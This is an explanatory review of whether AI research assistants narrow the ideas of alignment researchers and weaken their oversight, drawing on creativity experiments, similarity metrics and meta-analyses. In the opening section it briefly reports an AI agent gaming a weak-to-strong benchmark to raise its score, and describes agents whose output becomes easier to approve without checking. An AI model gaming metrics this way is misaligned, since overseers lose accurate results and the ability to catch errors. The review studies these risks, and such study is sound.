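# Does AI research assistance narrow the ideas of the people meant to oversee AI?

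## What must a person be able to do to oversee AI research?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their developers intend, and how to check whether they do. Much of it is experimental. A team might train a language model (a program that produces text, like the one behind ChatGPT) to be more honest, then put it in situations where it has an incentive to lie and count the lies. The count is only a proxy for what the team wants to know, because nobody can safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers then have to judge what the results mean for the real system. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, count this judgement among the hardest parts of the work.

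Researchers increasingly share their work with AI. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and they see a possible role for AI at every stage. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a new training method makes a model more honest. Her AI assistant proposes ten experiments, runs the three she approves and writes up the results. She is the overseer because she remains responsible for what the report claims.

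Engineers call such an arrangement a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to several traditions: the pilot who must step in when the autopilot fails, the officer who must authorize a weapon to fire, and the person whose feedback trains a machine-learning system. For Chan and colleagues, people oversee AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. A researcher who clicks "approve" on a plan she has not understood is therefore in the loop but is not overseeing the research.

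### Four abilities

The researcher must first be able to think of experiments that the AI assistant has not proposed. If it proposes ten, all ten might test the model in a chat window and none might test what it does when it runs code unattended. She will notice the gap only if she thinks of the missing experiment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how the company had nine copies of its Claude model propose, run and analyse their own alignment experiments. When all nine started from the same place, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress than when staff suggested a different, deliberately vague starting point to each.

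Alternative ideas from people do not always help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) started 30 runs of AI agents from ideas by experienced researchers. These runs did no better than 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. However, the study used fixed benchmarks to determine which methods worked. A person's extra ideas presumably matter more where no benchmark can be used this way.

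An overseer must also be able to tell good proposals from bad ones before any results are in, a skill researchers call "research taste". Anthropic suggests that volume might make up for a lack of taste. If experiments take few resources, a researcher can test ten proposals and keep what works. But that requires a reliable way to measure what works, which alignment research often lacks. Bowkis and colleagues describe many alignment research tasks as hard to supervise, meaning that the tasks have no clear criteria for success and that human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

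A person overseeing AI research must also notice errors in the results. One of Anthropic's agents was supposed to find better ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one. On mathematics problems, it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer, which was usually right. This raised the score, but the staff disqualified the entry because they understood why the score had risen. Other errors are harder to anticipate because a person would seldom make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. Errors are also harder to catch when there are too many results to check. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues produced far more methods than anyone could rerun, so each agent had to write a short paper on its method before seeing the result.

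Finally, a person must be able to see what a whole body of research leaves out. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is safe but all rest on the same unstated assumption about how models work. Suppose each paper has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If only the shared assumption can be wrong, the chance is one in ten. A reader who checks the papers one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

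### Three suspected harms

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of ideas across a group of people. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a review of earlier experiments, treats it as a loss of diversity in meaning across users that can occur even while each person's work improves. If alignment researchers everywhere consult similar models, their lists of experiments may start to resemble one another. That would damage the supply of alternatives, and it would damage the view of the whole field even more, because a colleague who would otherwise have asked an unusual question would be working from the same list as everyone else.

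A person may also gradually start accepting an AI's suggestions instead of judging them. Anchoring occurs when a suggestion someone has already seen pulls their later ideas or judgements towards it. Automation bias means following an automated system's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Automation complacency means checking a system less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has mostly been right. Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly grant an AI agent permission stop paying close attention to what they permit. These problems weaken both the choice among proposals and the search for errors, because the overseer has stopped using abilities they still have.

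Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Newcomers may never acquire the skill, because AI did the work through which people normally learn it. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers with less hands-on involvement could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to identify errors. Error-spotting is therefore the ability most likely to suffer, but researchers who lose this knowledge would probably also struggle to rank proposals or invent new ones.

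Each harm can occur without the others. Suppose five researchers in five laboratories study their assistants' proposals closely, reject the weak ones, and all choose the same experiment as the best. Everyone judged well and nobody lost a skill, but the field has run the same experiment five times. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found a similar pattern among short-story writers. Readers rated stories by writers with access to AI ideas as more novel and more useful, but those stories also resembled one another more.

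Suppose the five researchers work on unrelated questions but approve whatever their assistants send because the last fifty reports were fine. Their ideas are as varied as ever and their skills are intact, but they miss the error in the fifty-first report. Another researcher has left all her statistics to the assistant for three years. She chooses her own questions and reads every report skeptically, but she can no longer tell when an analysis uses the wrong test.

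### How researchers measure variety

Most studies of homogenization rely on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors A and B:

cos θ = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. In principle the result lies between −1 and 1. According to *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a paper on automated grading, text embeddings in practice score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means closer meaning. One minus the similarity gives a semantic distance.

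Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose Ana and Ben each propose two experiments, first on their own and then with the same AI assistant.

| | Ana's ideas | Ben's ideas | Average similarity within each list | Average similarity across the two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | (1, 0) and (4, 3) | (0, 1) and (3, 4) | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| With AI | (1, 0) and (4, 3) | (1, 0) and (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.90 |

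For Ana's own pair, the top of the fraction is 1 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 4 and the lengths are 1 and 5, which gives 4/5 = 0.80. Without AI, the four pairings of one of Ana's ideas with one of Ben's score 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.96, an average of 0.54. With AI, they score 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 1, an average of 0.90. Each list is just as varied as before, so neither Ana nor Ben can notice the change. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) reports this pattern in a comparison of ChatGPT with a deck of cards that prompt creative thinking. Individual lists were equally varied with either tool, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT.

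Cosine similarity between whole texts can miss important differences between ideas. "Tell the model that its answers will be checked, then count its lies" and the same sentence with "will not be checked" share nearly all their words but test opposite conditions. In *StructSim*, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe two ideas for cleaning laundry with microbubbles. In one, the bubbles stick to the dirt and float it away. In the other, ultrasound makes the bubbles vibrate and shake the dirt loose. They asked 12 engineers which of two variants was closer to an original idea. Cosine similarity matched the engineers' majority choice in about 52% of 233 comparisons, barely better than chance.

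Many of those comparisons were designed to be difficult. When one variant kept the core mechanism and the other kept only a secondary feature, the embeddings matched the engineers' judgments about 80% of the time. When both variants kept the core mechanism and differed in some other part, the match rate fell to between 3% and 5%. Embeddings therefore capture a change of basic approach fairly well but capture finer differences very badly, and in an experiment the finer difference may be the control condition.

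A similarity score also needs a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that language models all give much the same answers. Answers to unrelated prompts had a typical similarity of about 0.11, but answers to the same prompt reached 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Averaging whole sets of texts hides even more of the differences between them. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of AI-generated research ideas, sets of papers with almost no paper in common had average vectors with a similarity of 0.87.

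Some researchers sort ideas into categories and count them instead. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) treats embedding similarity as a coarse signal and counts the distinct claims in a set of answers. Chen and colleagues sorted their agents' methods into families and computed the entropy, which is zero when every method belongs to one family and highest when the methods are spread evenly across all families. These measures are easier to interpret, but they depend on how the categories are defined.

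### What different kinds of evidence can show

In a randomized experiment, chance decides who gets AI help, so if the groups differ by more than luck can explain, the help must have caused the difference. Doshi and Hauser assigned 293 writers at random to work alone, with one AI idea or with up to five. Results from this design can hold even when the measure is poor. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, reanalysed the stories with three embedding models, one of them badly suited to the task, and the AI-assisted stories were more alike under all three. A common adjustment to the vectors reversed the result, but Liu and Shu attribute the reversal to a flaw in the adjustment. Experiments can also separate one use of AI from another. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026),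 collective diversity fell when AI supplied the ideas but held up when AI refined ideas that people already had. Most such experiments are short, however, and an hour of story writing can't show much about how a skill fades over years.

Before-and-after comparisons use real work, such as texts from before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but they mix AI's effect with that of anything else that changed at the time. Liu and Shu found that answers on two technical question-and-answer sites became markedly more similar after ChatGPT, at least by one embedding measure. The answers had also grown longer, from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other, and this measure gives longer texts higher similarity scores whatever they are about. When Liu and Shu replaced every answer with a random one of nearly the same length, similarity rose just as much.

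Publication records cover working scientists over many years, which no experiment does. They can show that papers written with AI cluster on fewer topics. But scientists choose whether to use AI, and if those in crowded fields with plenty of data adopt it first, the same correlation would appear even if AI had narrowed nothing.

The remaining kind of evidence is argument, and much of the case about overseers still depends on it. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of automation studies to argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the capacities that oversight requires. Such an argument can identify a mechanism before anyone has run the decisive study, but it cannot establish the size of the effect. They also describe a "potential" feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve fluent work, and training on those approvals then produces agents whose work is even easier to approve without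 careful checking.

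## Do people who brainstorm with AI end up with more similar ideas?

In most experiments they do, although the average effect is small and one of the largest experiments had the opposite result. Much of the evidence comes from short creative tasks, such as inventing a toy or writing an eight-sentence story. Most participants used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, which are outdated by the end of 2026. The experiments can show that AI help is able to make people's ideas more similar, but not how strongly a current model does so.

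### Short stories

Doshi and Hauser recruited writers in the United Kingdom through an online platform and did not select them for writing skill. Each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Of the two groups with AI help, one could ask GPT-4 for a single three-sentence story idea and the other for up to five. They could not change the prompt, talk to the model or copy its text. Nearly nine in ten of the writers in these two groups asked for an idea.

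Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had received help. Access to one AI idea raised ratings of novelty by 5.4% and of usefulness by 3.7%. Access to five raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%. Usefulness here meant that a story suited its audience and might grow into a publishable book. The gains went mostly to writers who had scored low on a short creativity test, in which they named ten words as different from one another as possible. Writers with high scores wrote well-rated stories with or without AI.

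Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Stories were 0.87 points closer to the average when the writer could get one AI idea and 0.72 points closer when the writer could get five. Unassisted stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points from lowest to highest, so these shifts amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Assisted stories were also about 5% more similar to the AI's ideas than unassisted stories, as we would expect if writers anchored on those ideas.

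Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma. If readers prefer AI-assisted stories, each writer has a reason to use AI, but stories become less varied as more writers use it. But the writers in the experiment did not rate their own stories higher when they had help, so the incentive would have to come from readers and publishers.

### How a group loses ideas while every list improves

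An invented example shows the arithmetic behind the dilemma. Ana, Ben and Carla each list experiments that might reveal whether a language model is honest, and a panel rates every experiment from 1 to 10. In the table, experiments labeled with numbers are their own ideas, and those labeled with letters are ones an AI assistant suggests to all three.

| | Working alone | Working with the same AI |
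|---|---|---|
| Ana's list | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, P, Q, R, S, T |
| Ben's list | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 5, P, Q, R, S, T |
| Carla's list | 2, 8, 9, 10 | 8, P, Q, R, S, T |
| Experiments per person | 4 | 6 |
| Average rating of each list | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Distinct experiments in the group | 10 | 8 |

Working alone, each person has one experiment that the panel rates 8 and three weaker ones rated 5, 4 and 3. With AI, they all keep their best experiment and replace the other three with the same five AI suggestions, each rated 7. Every list is longer and better, but the group has dropped seven experiments and gained only five. Nobody will run the dropped experiments, even if one of them was the only test that would have caught the model lying.

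The result depends on how many people use the assistant. Ana by herself goes from four experiments to six with AI, while Ana and Ben together have seven distinct experiments either way. Suppose each further person would add three new experiments without AI but only one with it. The group would then lose experiments by using AI from the third person on, and the loss would grow with each person added. Thirty people would have 91 distinct experiments without AI and 35 with it. A study that looked at one user at a time would find an improvement in every case.

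### ChatGPT against a deck of cards

Anderson and colleagues studied lists of this kind. They analysed the results of 33 people, after excluding three who had not followed the instructions. Each participant spent eight minutes on each of four problems, two with ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts such as "Turn it upside down". One problem was how to make a stuffed toy more fun to play with, and another was what would happen if gravity suddenly became very weak. The researchers asked for as many ideas as possible, and for ideas that no one else would think of.

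People using ChatGPT listed about 15% more ideas and covered 27% more categories, but their ideas were more similar. The average distance between an idea and the average of the whole group fell from 0.28 to 0.24, or roughly half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.47). With so few participants, this estimate is very uncertain, and the data only just exclude an effect of zero.

Participants' ideas were closer in meaning when they used ChatGPT than when they used the cards, but Anderson and colleagues could not show that ChatGPT led to fewer unique ideas. Participants averaged 0.74 ideas that nobody else had with ChatGPT and 0.97 with the cards, a gap that chance could easily explain. The cards are designed to push people in odd directions, and no group worked without a tool, so it is unclear how much of the difference in similarity came from ChatGPT narrowing people's ideas and how much from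 the cards broadening them.

About two-thirds of the participants wrote down their own ideas before consulting ChatGPT. Their ideas were just as similar to other people's as those of participants who went straight to ChatGPT. This suggests that thinking first may not be enough to keep ideas from converging, although a sample of this size could have missed a moderate benefit.

### Toys made from a brick and a fan

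The most extreme numbers come from experiments originally designed to measure the quality of ideas. Lee and Chung (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity*, had participants use GPT-3.5 to choose a gift for a teenager, make a toy or find new uses for unwanted items. Others searched the web or worked without help. Each person submitted one idea, and outside judges rated those from the ChatGPT groups clearly higher. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the original analysis without new participants and got the same results, with effects on creativity between d = 0.32 and d = 1.88.

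In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) compared the same submissions with one another. They accept that ChatGPT improved the average idea, but argue that brainstorming needs a varied pool of ideas and that the pool had become less varied. *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, which Terwiesch co-directs, reports that ideas were significantly less diverse with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons.

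In the toy task, participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. In the ChatGPT group, 94% of the ideas shared overlapping concepts, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea in the group without AI was unique.

The 45 comparisons all draw on the same five experiments, so they are not 45 separate confirmations. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that one of the five showed no clear drop in diversity. The researchers suspect that its task was so constrained that there was little variety to lose. The magazine also reports that participants often typed similar prompts into ChatGPT. Each person submitted only one idea, so people who all accepted the model's most common answer would look much more alike than if each had submitted ten, because their own thinking could have appeared in the later entries.

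Lee and Chung's claims are about individual ideas, and the reanalysis does not refute them. According to Scimex's *Struggling with a creative task?*, a summary for journalists, they concluded that ChatGPT was good at improving ideas step by step but did not produce radically new ones. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, cite a 2025 publication by Lee and Chung for the point that AI's effect on collective diversity needs more research. The two teams seem to agree about the facts of the experiments but disagree about which outcome matters more.

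### An experiment in which AI ideas raised diversity

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in a much larger sample than Anderson and colleagues had. The researchers collected 3,414 ideas from 844 volunteers in 48 countries, many of them recruited through a newsletter for creative professionals or Reddit. The task was to think of a creative use for a tire, a pair of pants, a shoe, a table or a bottle.

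Before writing anything, participants ranked a set of example ideas by creativity. All six examples in the control group came from people who had done the task earlier, while GPT-3.5 had written some of the examples in the other groups. The researchers varied whether the set contained few or many AI ideas and whether they were labeled as AI-written. Each new idea became an example for the next participants, and the chain restarted with fresh examples after every 20 participants.

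Ideas were more diverse in the groups that saw many AI examples. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured the gap with Cliff's delta, which is 0 when two groups do not differ and 1 when every value in one group is higher than every value in the other. It was 0.31 when participants knew which examples were from AI and 0.26 when they did not. With few AI examples, the effect was much smaller (0.11) without labels, and there was no clear effect with labels. Creativity scores were practically the same in every group, so in this experiment AI made the collection of ideas more varied without making individual ideas better. Doshi and Hauser, by contrast, found that AI improved individual ideas but made the collection less varied.

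In the control group, ideas became more alike as each chain went on, presumably because each person built on what the last few had written. The average distance between ideas fell by about 0.4 points per step on a 100-point scale. In the groups with many AI examples, the distance stayed level or rose slightly. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI examples partly "reset" a group that was converging on its own.

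The choice of model cannot explain the disagreement with the other experiments, because Lee and Chung's participants and Anderson and colleagues' also used GPT-3.5. Ashkinaze and colleagues emphasize the difference between passive exposure and active use. Their participants only saw AI ideas among human ones, whereas Lee and Chung's asked ChatGPT to solve the problem. That difference may well matter, but it doesn't explain the short-story results. Doshi and Hauser's writers didn't converse with the model either. They pressed a button, read three sentences and wrote their own text, and their stories still became more similar.

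The comparison groups may better explain the difference. Doshi and Hauser compared people who saw AI ideas with people who saw nothing. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who saw a mixture of AI and human ideas with people who saw only human ones. Other people's ideas can anchor a person just as AI ideas can, so this second control group had already lost some variety. The results can both be true if AI ideas reduce variety among people who would otherwise think for themselves and increase it among people who would otherwise copy one another. A group that saw no examples would have tested this directly, but the second experiment did not include one.

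The task may also have contributed. A tire has many possible uses, and none stands out as the best. De Rooij and Biskjaer found in their review that AI makes ideas converge less in such open-ended exercises than in tasks with a more definite problem to solve.

### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Two of them cover AI and diversity, and they differ considerably in size.

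*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reviews 28 studies with 8,214 participants. It reports effects as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. People with AI help produced somewhat more creative work than people without it (g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86). The diversity estimate comes from only six results, in four studies with 1,017 participants in total, and those results varied far more than chance would explain. The estimate stayed negative when any single result was left out, but it ranged from −0.66 to −0.95.

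With so few studies, the choice of which to include matters even more. Holzner and colleagues included the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues in their review, but used it only to compare the creativity of humans and AI, so the main contrary result has no influence on their diversity estimate. That estimate does include a study of short stories by 59 people and 60 language models. Their table lists this study among the comparisons of humans with AI, not among the studies of how well people create with AI help, so its result may reflect how similar the models' own stories are more than how similar people's work becomes when they use a model.

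De Rooij and Biskjaer had more data, pooling 61 results from 19 studies. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an overall effect of d = 0.334 toward greater similarity. They describe this as small but robust, and they found no sign that journals' preference for positive results had produced it. According to Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026), they included only studies that compared people using AI with people working alone. That rule fits the question better than Holzner and colleagues' mixture does, but it also seems to exclude designs like the one with example ideas from other participants, where nobody works entirely alone.

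We can roughly compare the two estimates by assuming that similarity scores follow a bell curve with and without AI. If d is 0.334, the typical AI-assisted piece is closer to the rest of its group than about 63% of unassisted pieces are to theirs. If g is 0.86, the figure is about 81%. With no effect, it would be 50%. The newer, broader estimate is more credible, and it describes a tendency that few users would notice in their own work.

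The effect also varies widely with how people use AI. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people developed product ideas with a language model. Their ideas were significantly more diverse when the model asked them questions than when it took the lead and answered in one go. In a follow-up, people worked through several rounds with a model that took the lead, and their ideas did not converge.

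### Do newer models have the same effect?

Two studies from 2026 used newer models, but neither observed people working with them. Terwiesch and colleagues compared students' ideas for products that would appeal to college students and cost less than $50 with ideas that language models had generated on their own. Potential customers were, on average, more willing to buy the products GPT-4 proposed, and its ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth, but they were less diverse as a set. More recent models produced more varied ideas than older ones but still less varied than the students', although some combinations of models and prompts came close.

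This gives some reason to expect a weaker effect with current models, because people are less likely to converge on the same ideas when the suggestions are more varied. But the evidence is indirect. A model could offer a hundred different ideas in a laboratory test and still show most users the same three, because most users ask the obvious question and read only the first few ideas.

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the US electoral college using three different prompts, then used GPT-5 to score the structure of every essay. Scores for how the essays connected their points became far more uniform, with variance falling by between 70% and 78%, but the number of perspectives in an essay varied more than before. Whether depth of argument became more varied depended on the prompt,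 and specific instructions about structure led to more variety.

No student took part in the rewriting, so none could reject a change. The study is still a useful warning against relying on a single similarity score, because people's arguments can become more similar in organization without becoming more similar in content. Less variety is also not always harmful. Few teachers would object, for example, if essays varied less in structure because the incoherent ones had become coherent.

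### From stories and toys to research

One of the diversity studies that Holzner and colleagues pooled comes much closer to the work of an overseer. It tested GPT-4 with 310 people at a university who wrote research proposals. For participants from academia, Holzner and colleagues found a larger loss of diversity (g = −1.26) than in their overall estimate. These participants also seemed to gain nothing in return, since across the whole review, AI help made laypeople's work more creative (g = 0.65) but had no clear effect on the work of people in academia or business.

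If this pattern held for alignment researchers, they would get the drawback of AI brainstorming without the benefit. But the figure for academics comes from only two results, and one of them is the comparison of 59 people with 60 language models. The plausible range runs from −2.34, a very large effect, to −0.19, a small one. The review also uses "academia" loosely, to cover both students and experienced scientists.

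There are reasons to expect experts to converge less than the writers and toy designers did. They know the standard ideas in their field and can recognize when a model is repeating them. They also have a strong incentive to be different, since journals rarely reward someone for proposing what a rival has already published. Anderson and colleagues offered their participants no such incentive, and the participants converged even though the instructions asked for ideas that no one else would have. Researchers can also see one another's work, which most participants in these experiments could not, although two laboratories with the same plan may not find out until one publishes a paper months later.

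There are also reasons to expect more convergence. A research problem usually comes with a fixed aim, known methods and a limited budget, so it is more like the definite problems where de Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest effect than like listing uses for a tire. If the problem also has an obvious next step, a model will probably suggest that step to everyone who asks.

It is unclear which control group is most like researchers. A scientist who reads the same papers and attends the same conferences as her colleagues is in some ways like a participant who sees six examples from previous participants. For her, AI suggestions might bring in methods from outside the field and break up a consensus. A newcomer with an unusual background is more like the writer who works alone, so AI suggestions could narrow her ideas more.

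The value of variety also differs between these tasks. Terwiesch and colleagues point out that success in product design depends on the best idea, because a company can discard the rest. A group that loses many mediocre ideas but keeps its best one has lost little. When people search for faults in an AI system, each test may catch a problem that the others miss, so losing even an experiment rated mediocre may matter. On the other hand, research has standards of correctness that stories lack. If five teams abandon five flawed statistical methods for the same sound one, their work becomes more similar and also better. A similarity score cannot distinguish this from five teams making the same mistake.

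The experiments were also very short. Participants spent less than two and a half minutes on each response in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study, and eight minutes on each problem in Anderson and colleagues'. A research project lasts for months or years, and data and colleagues can change its direction during that time. Doshi and Hauser expect that AI ideas might matter less in longer stories, where a three-sentence suggestion guides less of the text. The same could be true of a long project if the suggestion concerns one analysis within it, but a suggestion about which project to begin would affect all the work.

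## Why does the variety fall, and can better tools restore it?

AI help could make people's ideas more alike in three ways. The models may offer everyone similar ideas, people may anchor on the ideas they see, or people may pick familiar suggestions even when they receive plenty of unusual ones. Whether a better tool would help depends on the cause, because it can offer more varied suggestions but can't make people choose the unusual ones.

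The evidence best supports the explanation that AI tools give different people similar suggestions and that people anchor on them. Neither would be enough alone to reduce variety. Scientists also seem to prefer safe and familiar ideas, but it is less clear that this makes their ideas more alike.

### Do models offer everyone similar ideas?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success. A researcher may therefore gain little variety by consulting a second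 assistant.

These numbers look more alarming than they are, because answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues accounted for this and still found a smaller effect, with the answers in *Artificial Hivemind* scoring above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs of answers with clearly different ideas. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study can show that models vary less than people do, because neither includes human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but gave up when they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

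Research ideas can repeat just as heavily. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. They listed the titles of earlier ideas in the prompt and told the model to avoid repeating them, but only about 200 ideas per topic remained after they removed near-duplicates. Yet 79 experts reviewed a selection of the AI's ideas alongside ideas from 49 researchers and rated the AI's as more novel. These findings are compatible because the experts judged one idea at a time, and an idea can be new to a reviewer even if the model would suggest it to everyone who asked.

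The same team's follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, compared the results when people carried out AI and human ideas. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a sign that promising AI ideas may get worse once someone implements them.

The largest study of AI-generated hypotheses is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It began with 121,640 preprints, or papers posted before peer review. Most were in biology and medicine, and the rest were in social science and chemistry. An OpenAI model extracted each paper's central puzzle, the background facts and the authors' hypotheses. One puzzle is why people repay small loans more reliably when a whole group is liable than when each person borrows alone, and the author's hypothesis is that group members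 watch and pressure one another. Bao and colleagues gave 26 models the puzzles and background facts, but not the hypotheses, and asked for explanations. They discarded any background that nearly gave away the authors' answer.

Nineteen of the models answered directly. The other seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before answering, and two of these also searched the web. For any given paper, the direct models' hypotheses were more alike than those of any other group. The reasoning models covered a wider range of ideas than the direct models, but the data do not show whether that range was wider or narrower than the scientists'.

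All the models proposed null hypotheses less often than the scientists, who seldom proposed them either. A null hypothesis states that there is no effect or no difference. This gap would matter to someone overseeing alignment research, who needs to rule out the possibility that a new training method did nothing for honesty. Bao and colleagues blame the scarcity of published null results, which leaves models with few examples to learn from. The task may also have contributed, because a question about why group loans do better assumes that they do.

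The newest of the 26 models date from 2025. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, tested newer ones against 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they gave nine models the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier studies it built on and asked each model for a new research idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the human and AI ideas by motivation and by method.

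| Source of the ideas | Motivation: connect separate lines of work | Method: combine existing approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| Nine models (range) | 47.1–64.2% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 49.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 71.1% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning off | 52.2% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on | 59.1% | 30.7% |

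The models repeatedly proposed combining one thing with another. Scientists more often proposed replacing a single component that did not work well, which was the main step in about 9% of their ideas and 1% of the ideas from the two models in this part of the analysis. Although those two models came from different companies, their ideas were more similar to each other (0.83) than to the human idea for the same paper (0.72 and 0.78).

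The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the scientists' ideas had survived months of work and peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. Giving a model a short list of papers and asking it to find gaps across them also steers it toward connecting them. But the pattern persisted when Chen, Zhao and Cohan reworded the request, and it did not weaken when they gave two of the models summaries of the full papers.

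Reasoning widened the range of ideas in one of the two studies and narrowed it in the other. Chen, Zhao and Cohan switched reasoning on and off within the same model, which is a cleaner test than comparing different models, but they did this with only two models. The results could both be correct, because the studies measured different things. If a model connected a new pair of fields each time, its ideas would score as varied on a measure based on embeddings, but they would all fall into the category of connecting separate work. It would therefore be unwise to assume that reasoning models have solved the problem.

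### Do people anchor on what they see?

Similar suggestions only matter if people follow them. Psychologists have studied this tendency, which they call fixation, for decades, and *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) reviews the results. Product developers who first look at existing products come up with fewer and less novel ideas. In one experiment, participants borrowed from examples even after the experimenters told them not to. Experts seem more prone to fixation than novices, because deep knowledge makes their thinking less flexible. This makes it less likely that expertise will protect researchers from converging on the same ideas.

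Those older studies did not involve AI, but in Doshi and Hauser's short-story experiment, writers who had AI help moved towards the AI's ideas. Anchoring makes a group more alike when everyone anchors on the same thing. If Ana instead anchors on one suggestion and Ben on a very different one, each may think less broadly, but they can end up as far apart as before.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) tested this by repeating the short-story task with more varied suggestions. Wan and Kalman first gave GPT-4 one of the original prompts 30 times. The plots had an average similarity of 91 on a 100-point scale, so writers in the original experiment had probably been reading much the same plot. They then had ChatGPT invent ten personas with different cultural backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking, such as Carlos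 from the Caribbean, who loves comedy. GPT-4o wrote 30 plots in the style of each persona, and plots from different personas had an average similarity of 83.

Finally, they recruited 100 people through the same online platform and analysed 97 of their stories. Some participants worked alone, while others could ask for one plot or up to five, drawn at random from the 300. The assisted stories were no more alike than the unassisted ones. Average similarity to the centre of the group was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one plot and 90.2 with up to five. In the original experiment, AI help had raised this score by 0.87 points with one plot and 0.72 with up to five.

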